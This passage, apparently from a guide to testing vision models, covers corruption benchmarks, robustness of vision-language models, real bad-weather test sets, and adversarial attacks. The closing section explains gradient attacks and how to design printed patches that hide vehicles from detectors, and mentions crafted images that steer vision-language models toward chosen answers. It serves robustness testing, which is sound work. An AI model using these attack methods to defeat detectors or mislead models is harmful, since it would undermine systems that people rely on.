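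The researchers fine-tuned one model on other images with the same six distortions to check that the test was solvable. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The distorted images therefore contained much more usable information than people or models without this fine-tuning had extracted from them.

### Why another study found people ahead

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that earlier tests had underestimated the gap between networks and people because they used only a few fixed levels of corruption.

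Their method replaces the five levels with a continuous scale. For each corrupted image, they estimated how much of the original's visual information survived, using Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). The degradation v is 1 − VIF, so it is 0 for an intact image and 1 when no visual information is left. They then plotted accuracy against v and took the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy when every degree of degradation counts equally.

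ImageNet-C has large gaps on this scale. Its motion blur images cover only 33% of the range and its Gaussian blur images 56%, while its Gaussian noise images cover almost none of the milder half. These gaps can change how networks compare: two versions of one network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better over the full range.

Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks on 14 corruptions and recruited 7,718 people online, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% over the range of median blur, a type of smoothing. That was 63.5% of the human score, which implies that people averaged about 84%. The best networks beat people under Gaussian noise, but only when v was above 0.85 and little of the picture was left.

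The choice of distortions better explains the disagreement with LAION-C than viewing time does. People are very good at recognizing blurred images, and blur is prominent in the continuous-severity study but absent from LAION-C. LAION-C does include images covered with hundreds of stickers, which people are bad at recognizing. Viewing time can't explain the disagreement because people had more than ten times as long in the LAION-C experiment, which should have helped them, but they still lost to the models.

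The range of damage tested also affects the comparison. Human accuracy falls slowly at first, then steeply once most of the information has gone, so a test with many mild images favours people, and one that goes down to chance level gives models more chance to outperform them. Shen and colleagues also looked for models that match people at every degree of damage, and a model can beat people on average, as in LAION-C, without doing that. Many of the 21 networks they tested were variants of ResNet-50, and EVA was not included.

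In these experiments, the best models handled some strange kinds of damage better than people did, but people handled blur better than the networks did. Neither study tested models from 2026, which may have narrowed the gap on blur.

Human results are useful to a tester even if nobody plans to replace a human observer. If people can recognise a blurred truck, the image still contains enough information to identify it, and a better model could in principle do so too. An image that people can't recognise may still contain useful information, since models fine-tuned on LAION-C's distortions found information that people had missed. Human results are also a poor guide to which corruptions are interchangeable for networks. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people almost identically, while heavy Gaussian noise hurt most networks more than heavy uniform noise. Testers should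 therefore use the kind of noise that their own sensor produces.

### Vision-language models

Researchers usually test VLMs with multiple-choice questions about corrupted images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, used 42 corruptions at three severities and seven on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Their main results cover nine open models and two sets of questions. The MMBench questions are mainly about what is visible in the picture, and the MMMU-Pro questions are professional-level and come from many subjects.

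How bad an image looked poorly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, the most severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3. The worst losses, up to 34 points, came from geometric distortion and from upsampling, a resizing step that leaves artefacts in the picture. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because image encoders cut a picture into small patches, and warping and resampling disturb the layout of each patch while a change in brightness does not. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, with the same main result.

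This matters in practice because most systems resize images before the model receives them, and a careless resizing step could do more harm than bad weather. Some of the severity labels may also be wrong. Glass blur, oddly, did the most damage at its lowest setting and the least at its highest, and Becker and colleagues had already found badly scaled severity levels in other toolkits.

Larger models were not reliably more robust to degradation. On MMBench, the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their score on clean images in 3.8% of degradation settings. For InternVL3.5, the share was 9.8% at 4 billion parameters and 9.0% at 14 billion.

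A VLM can also answer some questions without the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model may therefore look robust on MMMU-Pro because it hardly used the images. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the accuracy lost to a corruption by the accuracy lost when the image is removed. The ratio for the strongest upsampling was 66% on MMBench, so it removed about two thirds of the benefit of having the image.

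Small differences on MMMU-Pro also mean little, because the researchers used only 532 of its questions. A score of 35% on that many questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The paper also reports mCE on MMBench, but with Gemma-3-12B as the reference model instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9. This score cannot be compared with an ImageNet-C classifier's score of 63, because the tasks, corruptions and reference models are all different.

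*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which combines 40 corruption types with 34 abilities, so a user can look up, for example, how well a model recognises objects in blurred pictures. On a reduced version of the test, the average score of 11 models fell from 65.0 on clean images to 60.1 on corrupted ones. GPT-4o fell from 70.5 to 62.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 79.7 to 73.2. Of the corruption groups, blur had the lowest average score, at 55.1.

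Geometric changes were the mildest group in MLLM-IC, with an average of 63.9, although geometric distortion was among the worst corruptions in VLM-RobustBench. In MLLM-IC, a geometric change applies one transformation to the whole picture. Distortions that bend separate regions are grouped under "shape change", which had a lower average of 59.3. Because category names like "geometric" cover different corruptions in different benchmarks, comparing results requires checking what each corruption does to the image. Qiu, Kan and He (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, later proposed sorting corruptions by whether they damage shape or texture, since the two lead to different kinds of error.

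### When a worse image gives a better score

Corruption sometimes raises a VLM's score. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported such improvements for whole models and tasks as well as for single images. These results alone don't show that mild degradation is generally harmless or helpful.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how image corruption affects individual answers. Many benchmark questions don't help with this, because the answer stays the same however the image is corrupted. The researchers therefore ran three small VLMs on 4,000 questions with corrupted images and kept 849 varied questions on which the answers changed with severity. The resulting test, BENCH-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities to each question's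 image.

Across 13 larger VLMs, accuracy fell by about seven points on average, with 12% of answers changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. If a mild blur spoiled four answers in a hundred and happened to correct five, accuracy would rise by one point, but nine answers would have changed and the model would be less predictable. The measured percentages would be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that were sensitive to degradation.

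A model can also keep the same answer while becoming less confident in it. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.50 on the corrupted one. Accuracy stays the same, although a little more damage might change the answer. Sui and colleagues measure the distance between the model's confidence in its answer and the ideal value, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here the distance grows from 0.10 to 0.50. Their Robustness Alignment Score is the reduction in this distance, −0.40 in this example, with extra penalties in two cases. These apply when a model becomes more decisive as its confidence gets less accurate, or less decisive as its confidence gets more accurate.

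The ranking of models depended on the measure. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, but mPLUG-Owl3 had the best alignment score. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images and the largest loss, from 66.7% to 55.2%, but it was still more accurate than most of the other models on the degraded images. For a system that passes only its confident answers to an operator, the change in confidence may matter as much as the change in accuracy.

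### Camouflaged objects

Degradation should be especially harmful when an object is already hard to distinguish from its surroundings. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tested this by applying eight corruptions at five severities to 2,026 photographs, mostly of camouflaged animals. The models mark the pixels that belong to the object, and are scored by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. For the truck box in the earlier IoU example, Dice would be 2 × 4,000/(5,000 + 5,000), or 0.80, compared with an IoU of 0.67.

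SINet-v2 scored 0.734 on clean images, the best of the tested models, but 0.549 under motion blur, a drop of 0.185. At the highest severity it scored 0.439. Gaussian noise lowered its score by 0.168 and Gaussian blur by 0.154, but fog and changes in brightness and contrast each lowered it by less than 0.01. Sayem explains that models find camouflaged objects by fine texture and faint edges, which blur and noise destroy but dimming the whole picture mostly preserves.

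The fog test shows that these models tolerate a pale image, but does not show that they can find a camouflaged vehicle in fog. It blends the whole picture with white, and even its heaviest fog leaves 56% of the contrast, compared with 14% in the severe case in the sample test matrix. The simulated fog is also the same at every distance, and the test adds no sensor noise after it.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also rose, from 0.024 to 0.039 for SINet-v2.

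### How testers go wrong

The most common mistake is to train on the test corruptions. Sayem also trained a model, RobustCODLite, on the eight test corruptions at severities 1 to 4. It kept 92% of its clean score under corruption, compared with 88% for SINet-v2, which had not trained on them. When RobustCODLite was trained without the corruptions, it kept 86.5%. The effect can be large, as with the fine-tuned model in the LAION-C study, which gained 30 points.

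It is reasonable to train a model on the conditions it will meet, but the test then measures how well it has learned those conditions and no longer indicates how it will handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they do. Michaelis and colleagues supply four extra corruptions for development (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that the main 15 can be saved for the final test. Nobody can be sure what a model pretrained on web images has seen, which is a reason to include at least one very unusual distortion.

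An average score can hide very low accuracy at high severities. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a plant disease classifier with 99.57% accuracy on clean images. When the researchers brightened the images, accuracy fell to 90.21% at the first of five severity levels and 23.85% at the fifth. The average over the five levels, about 56%, doesn't show that the classifier was still usable at the low end and useless at the high end. Averaging over several corruptions hides even more. SINet-v2 lost 9 points on average over all of COD10K-C, but 29.5 under the worst motion blur. A test report should show the score for every corruption and severity, and state the worst one next to the average.

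Most benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time, so they don't measure the effect of combinations such as haze and dusk. In a small experiment with one VLM, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) applied three corruptions at once and compared the damage with the sum of their separate effects. Two combinations did 0.93 times as much damage as the sum, perhaps because the corruptions destroyed some of the same information. Another combination, of elastic distortion, glass blur and pixelation, did 1.45 times as much.

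*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), which deals with robot control, recommends running the single and combined tests on the same cases and comparing the results case by case. Suppose that out of 100 images, a detector passes the same 70 with haze alone and with blur alone. With both together, it fails on 15 of those 70 but passes 5 of the other 30, so it passes 60 in all, a net loss of 10. If it had passed 15 of the other 30 instead, the net loss would have been zero, even though the result had changed for 30 images. Testers should therefore save the result for each image and run the combined tests on the same images as the single ones.

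## Checking against real bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar places

Corruptions only imitate fog or darkness, so a good score on corrupted images is useful only if it predicts the score on photographs taken in real fog or darkness. Checking this requires difficult photographs with reliable labels, which are scarce. Testers also have less control over real photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that images from a new setting usually have no matching originals. The objects, places and camera may therefore all differ from those in the clean test set, and any of these differences could lower the score.

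### Real test sets and what changes in them

The street scenes that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded in Switzerland for *ACDC* are the closest thing to a matched comparison. They drove in fog, rain, snow and darkness, one condition at a time, then drove the same routes in clear daylight and paired the frames by GPS. They selected 4,006 images, about 1,000 per condition, and had annotators label every pixel they could. The annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad image alone, then used the matching clear image and the video to label more. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

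ACDC uses the same classes as Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany, so a model trained on one set can run on the other. HRNet, a leading segmentation network of the time, had a mean IoU (averaged over the classes) of 80.4 on Cityscapes. When trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, it scored 35.3 overall and 20.6 on the night images. After training on ACDC's training images, it scored 75.0, so the pictures still contained most of the information it needed.

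Some of the 45-point drop comes from differences in cameras and cities between the two sets, not just from weather and darkness. Even within ACDC, the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. Scores on the paired clear images would help separate these effects, but the 2021 release has labels only for the difficult images. For detectors, Bijelic and colleagues' *Seeing Through Fog* (2020) provides driving scenes in bad weather with labelled boxes and data from several sensors.

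Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O*, a more general test for detectors, by searching the web for combinations such as "fog + bowl + tv". It has 6,782 images with 26,624 boxes, but only 961 images show bad weather. The others show sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects. A Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 mAP on ordinary COCO images averaged 16.4 across all six groups, but scored 25.1 on the weather images.

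The average can mislead someone who only cares about weather. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, averaged 17.1, while a Faster R-CNN with almost the same score on clean images averaged 19.3. On the weather images they scored almost the same, 30.0 and 30.1. DETR did worse mainly on sketches, cartoons, paintings and handmade objects.

EVA, the large network that also did best on LAION-C, led COCO-O in 2023, and HRNet's 75.0 was the best result in the original ACDC study. Newer models have probably passed both, so these scores are more useful for showing how much a shift can reduce performance than for judging current systems.

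Other test sets change the place, the sensor or the choice of photographs. WILDS is a collection of such tests, three of which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used in *Accuracy on the Line*:

- **FMoW-WILDS** has satellite images. Models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are scored on 2016 to 2018, in whichever region of the world they do worst.
- **iWildCam-WILDS** has animal photographs from automatic cameras at sites absent from the training set, with new angles, lighting and backgrounds.
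- **Camelyon17-WILDS** has tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training set, which stains and scans its slides differently.

ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNetV2 differs least from ImageNet, because its makers collected new photographs using the original procedure. Models still do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

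### Accuracy on the line

When many models' accuracy under some shift is plotted against their clean accuracy, the points often form a narrow curve. Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models and found that the curve becomes nearly straight if both accuracies are transformed by the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The probit turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

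A simplified case shows where the line could come from. Let the images of each of two classes form a round cloud of points with spread σ, and let a classifier separate the clouds with a flat boundary. If the centre of each cloud is a distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ). Now let bad conditions multiply the distance by α and the spread by γ. The accuracy becomes

Φ(αm / γσ)

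and its probit is α/γ times the old one. This factor is the same for every classifier, so they all fall on one line with slope α/γ. Miller and colleagues prove that the line survives, with a small error, if the shift also moves the clouds in a random direction in a space with many dimensions.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5% accuracy under the shift. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy would get 87.5%.

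Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its clean score. The table uses the line from the example and two invented models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Predicted under the shift | Measured under the shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.5% | 84% | +2.5 |
| B | 95% | 87.5% | 86% | −1.5 |

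Model A does better under the shift than its accuracy on clean images would predict, but model B is still right more often. Effective robustness helps a developer see whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general. The accuracy measured under the shift is more useful for choosing a model to use in those conditions.

Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy on shifted data. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

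On ImageNetV2, gains were small even for very large models. One trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the line predicted, so its effective robustness was 1.1.

Mao and colleagues use a simpler version for detectors, the COCO-O score minus 0.45 times the COCO score. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone with the newer PVTv2-B2 raised it from −0.4 to +4.3. Making the detector's later stages more elaborate barely changed it, which agrees with Michaelis and colleagues' results on corrupted images.

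### Where the line breaks

The table gives Miller and colleagues' results on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so 1.0 means a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
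| CIFAR-10 with artificial brightness changes | 0.940 |
| Animals at new camera sites, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Animals at new camera sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For the tissue samples, accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on images from a new one. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so a buyer could not choose between them by comparing their accuracy on familiar images alone.

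The fit for Gaussian noise is probably poor because ordinary noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. Adding noise therefore changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size, and classifiers that use the directions with little natural variation lose the most accuracy. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. The trends were also straighter on ImageNet-C than on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, so the problem may be smaller for full-size photographs. Even so, inferring a model's performance in low light from its clean accuracy would be unwise.

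Models pretrained on ImageNet did better on satellite images than models trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line. On the animal photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet makes a model more robust to changes in viewpoint, which helps at a new camera site but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. If so, pretraining on everyday photographs may improve robustness less for overhead reconnaissance than for ground cameras.

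Sakaridis and colleagues compared four networks on ACDC. HRNet did best after training on ACDC but worst when trained only on Cityscapes. They suspect that it had fitted Cityscapes too closely.

### Do artificial scores predict real ones?

Studies disagree on whether artificial corruptions are a good proxy for real conditions, but they measured quite different things. Taori and colleagues compared 204 classifiers and found that robustness to artificial shifts carried over little to natural ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026.

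| Study | Task | Artificial test | Real test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Classifying photographs | Average over many corruptions | ImageNetV2 | Correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness on the two |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Labelling the pixels of street scenes | 15 corruptions at severity 3 | ACDC | Correlation of 0.76 between scores on the two |
| Oei and colleagues | Estimating motion in video | Noise | The noisiest tenth of KITTI, a driving dataset | Similar relative robustness, with one exception |

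ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, with no more fog or blur than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues' result therefore shows that resistance to noise and blur does little to improve a model's performance on new ordinary photographs. They reached similar conclusions on other natural test sets, including ObjectNet and video frames, but none was designed to test bad weather. Their result does not establish whether performance on artificial blur predicts performance on real blur.

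The two correlations also measure different things, because Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy, while Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. A better network tends to do better on every test, so raw scores can correlate strongly even if the corruptions add no information beyond the clean score. This could be tested by checking whether corrupted scores predict ACDC results better than clean scores do. Many of the networks were also different sizes of the same few designs, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

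Agnihotri and colleagues' results for single conditions are more useful than their average:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.349 means that the artificial fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. This may be partly because the standard fog corruption, unlike real fog, does not vary with distance. Sakaridis and colleagues found that people, riders and bicycles were hardest to label in fog, probably because distant ones are both faint and small. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it imitates night poorly.

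"Reliable" is therefore too strong a word for fog and darkness, two of the conditions that matter most to military users. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong overall correlation, but it uses the same corruptions and real dataset, so it adds little independent support.

In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions to rendered videos and tested 17 models for optical flow (how far each pixel moves between two video frames), stereo (distance estimated using a pair of cameras) and scene flow (motion in three dimensions). Their snow is more realistic than ImageNet-C's because each flake follows a path through the 3D scene and appears in the right place in both cameras' images. They made rain, which ImageNet-C lacks, in the same way.

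The score is the difference between a model's output on the clean frame and its output on the corrupted one. For optical flow, it can be the average distance in pixels between the two estimates of motion. This method doesn't require knowing the correct output, but it measures stability rather than accuracy, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

A few weather effects dominate the averages. FlowNet2, an older model, ranked eighth of nine with an average change in output of 7.0 pixels, largely because rain changed its output by 64 pixels. It ranked third by its median change over the 20 corruptions, which was 1.5 pixels.

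*RobustSpring* states in its abstract that its evaluations "indicate real-world robustness", but the supporting experiment tested only optical flow models on noisy images. Some KITTI frames are noisy and have no clean versions, so Oei and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the other frames. Models that resisted artificial noise generally lost less accuracy on the noisy frames too. The exception, FlowFormer, did better than expected, perhaps because its training data included KITTI. The result is encouraging for noise, but the experiment didn't test real fog, rain or snow, and artificial rain and snow were among the corruptions that disturbed the optical flow models most.

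Corruption tests are therefore a reasonable way to screen models and find weaknesses, and the evidence for them is strongest for snow and noise. Showing that a system works in fog or at night requires real images. The section "Using simulation as a test" discusses whether fully simulated scenes predict real results better than corrupted photographs do.

### Building a small real test set

Even a few hundred well-chosen images can show whether a corruption test ranks the candidate models correctly. A random sample of footage would be mostly clear daylight, so testers should set a quota for each important condition, such as 100 images each for fog, night, rain and partly hidden vehicles. As with corruption tests, they should report the score for each condition alongside a weighted average.

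Returning to the same places in clear weather with the same camera is worthwhile because it helps separate the effect of the weather from that of the place. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vehicles at the sites where its training images came from, 70% at a new site in clear weather and 50% there in fog. The new site accounts for 10 points of the loss and the fog for 20. Without the clear images, the tester might blame fog for all 30. The clear images also help annotators label objects that are barely visible in the bad-weather images.

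Training and test images should come from different places and dates. If neighbouring frames of one video are in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by memorising the scene. Sakaridis and colleagues divided ACDC by location, so no area appears in both sets, and kept selected images from the same recording at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

A test set made up only of images that one particular model got wrong is good for finding faults, but its scores are a poor guide to performance in the field. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A.

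Scores from small samples also need confidence intervals. If a model classifies 70 of 100 independent images correctly, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the type Miller and colleagues use, is about 60% to 79%. With 280 of 400 correct, it is about 65% to 74%. A difference of three points between two models on 100 images could easily be due to chance.

Frames from one drive resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. A rough correction is

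effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where n is the number of images, k is the number from each drive and r is the correlation between results within a drive. With 100 images from five drives and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 15. It is therefore better to take a few images from many drives than many images from a few.

mAP has no equally simple formula for its interval. Testers can instead draw whole drives at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original set, and calculate mAP on that sample. After repeating this 1,000 times, they can report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only five drives even this range is unreliable, so the number of separate drives belongs in the test report next to the number of images.

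## Testing against camouflage, adversarial patches and other deliberate changes

Unlike the weather, an opponent can look for whatever a particular detector handles worst. Suppose a detector finds trucks in 98 out of 100 paint schemes. If the opponent learns which two schemes it misses and paints every truck in one of them, the detector will find none of the trucks, despite its 98% average. Testers therefore have to search for the worst result an opponent could cause. If they find no successful attack, that is only weak evidence that the detector is robust, because a better attack might still succeed.

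### Stating the threat model

An opponent can hide a truck from any camera by parking it in a garage, so a useful test needs limits on the opponent. A threat model sets these limits by stating what the opponent knows, what they are allowed to change and what they want to achieve.

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish three levels of opponent knowledge. In a white-box attack, the opponent has the model, including its internal numbers. In a grey-box attack, the opponent trains a substitute model on the available training data and attacks that instead. In a black-box attack, the opponent can only submit images and look at the outputs.

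Attackers can design images on a substitute model because images that fool one model often fool others. Gupta and Passerone report that Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to design misleading images that often made other large VLMs produce the answers the researchers had chosen. Keeping a fine-tuned model secret may therefore offer little protection if its foundation model is public.

A digital attack edits the image after the camera has recorded it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an opponent with that much access to a network could probably do something more destructive. A physical attack changes the scene, for example with paint, netting, decoys or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that makes a model misread or miss an object. Physical attacks can also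 use light. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe researchers using a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Their survey also covers patches that hid pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at once, so adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee safety.

The table gives four illustrative threat models.

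| The opponent wants to | May change | Knows | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a parked truck | Netting, paint, smoke | Which sensors are in use | Share of trucks missed |
| Hide a moving truck | One printed patch, up to 2 m wide, on the roof | The whole model | Extra misses compared with a plain patch |
| Waste the user's time or ammunition | Inflatable decoys | Which vehicles the detector looks for | False detections per real vehicle |
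| Corrupt images in transit | Every pixel, by up to 8 grey levels | The whole model | Accuracy under attack |

### Gradient attacks on pixels

Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. A gradient attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

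where x₀ is the original image, y is the right answer and L is the loss. For each colour value in the image, the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising that value would increase or reduce the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small step α. The clip function is the projection. It pulls back any value that has moved more than a set limit ε from the original or has left the valid range. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, take n steps of size ε/n. With a limit of 8 grey levels and ten steps, each step is 0.8 of a grey level.

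Such small changes can be enough because an attacker can make their effects add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image, and all the weights have the same size but varying signs. If random noise moves each value up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score about √150,528, or 388, times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a model can pass a noise test and still fail under attack.

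### Designing a patch that survives the camera

A pixel attack only has to work on one image. A printed patch has to keep working as the angle, distance and light change. Researchers model this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for the pattern δ that maximises the average loss

E[L(x ⊕ T(δ), y)]

Here x is a random image, T is a random change of angle, size or brightness, and x ⊕ T(δ) is the image with the changed patch pasted in. The range of T should match the conditions in which the detector will be used, because a patch designed for a narrower range will make the detector look more robust than it is. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) adds simulated weather to these changes, because aerial images are taken through a lot of air.

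Printing also changes the pattern. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, which came out on average 46% less saturated than requested. When they designed patches using only colours the printer could reproduce, the patches became more effective against three of six standard segmentation models but less effective against two of four detectors.

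A single patch designed for all vehicles is much weaker than a patch tailored to one picture. In a simulated test on 24 views, tailored patches with no printing limits made a segmentation model lose 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while a single patch for all vehicles made it lose only 6.5%. Pictures of a small patch making a whole vehicle vanish can therefore exaggerate the threat if the researchers optimised the patch for that picture.

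### Printed patches seen from above

Hartnett and colleagues made patches for four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. The table shows how the patches affected two of those versions when pasted digitally into test images. The scores are mAP by the COCO convention.

| Patch | Detector for cars in aerial photographs | Detector for a military vehicle in low drone images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 71 |
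| Small, random pattern | 40 | 71 |
| Small, optimised | 19 | 14 |
| Large, random pattern | 27 | 71 |
| Large, optimised | 0 | 2 |

The researchers then printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 m) square and put them on the roof of a Jeep or on the ground along its route through the Mojave Desert. A drone filmed the Jeep in 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

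The patches themselves were not defective. Close-up phone photographs of them caused many false detections, and a patch pasted digitally into a desert frame worked. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the main problem was scale. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. One patch covered the equivalent of 48 m of ground in the satellite images used to design it, which is 40 times the width of the printed version.

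They conclude that the real-world threat "may be overstated". However, they used random transformations to design only one of their eight patches, and those transformations changed only its size. That patch failed too, but a capable opponent would probably also vary the angle and lighting when designing one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that simple patches fail than that a capable opponent's would.

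Shrestha and colleagues did use EOT, and they compared every patch with a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They tested four detectors on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. Of the vehicles they detected without a patch, the detectors missed 3 to 7% with an optimised patch and 1 to 5% with the control. The optimised pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points, and without the control, the rest of the loss would have been wrongly attributed to it.

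Segmentation models were more vulnerable than detectors. SegFormer-B0, one of the two models used to design the patch, lost 12.7% of vehicles with a printable patch and 0.1% with the control, an ordinary marking on the roof. CLIPSeg, which finds whatever a text prompt describes, lost 33% with the control when the prompt was "a car". This was a larger loss than the optimised patches caused in any detector.

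The researchers also printed the patch at reduced scale and photographed two model vehicles with and without it. The detector still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs that matched the simulated altitudes. With no successes in 21 trials, the 95% upper limit on the patch's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%. This is above the 12.1% rate in simulation, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the patch. The pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they carry less information than 21 independent trials. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a clear answer would take on the order of 100 pairs.

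Other results from overhead imagery are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results, but they also cite *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which patches on and around real cars worked. From the air, printed patches seem much weaker than digital ones, but the trials are too few and too small to dismiss the printed ones.

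### Printed patches in street scenes

Patches have worked better at short range. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an early patch that fooled classifiers 98 to 99% of the time digitally and 93% of the time when printed and viewed from 1 metre. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed from a car as it approached a person with an A4 sheet on their chest. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when the sheet carried the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still worked after printing and in real scenes.

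These results say little about long-range surveillance. An A4 sheet is only three pixels wide to the example camera at 1 km.

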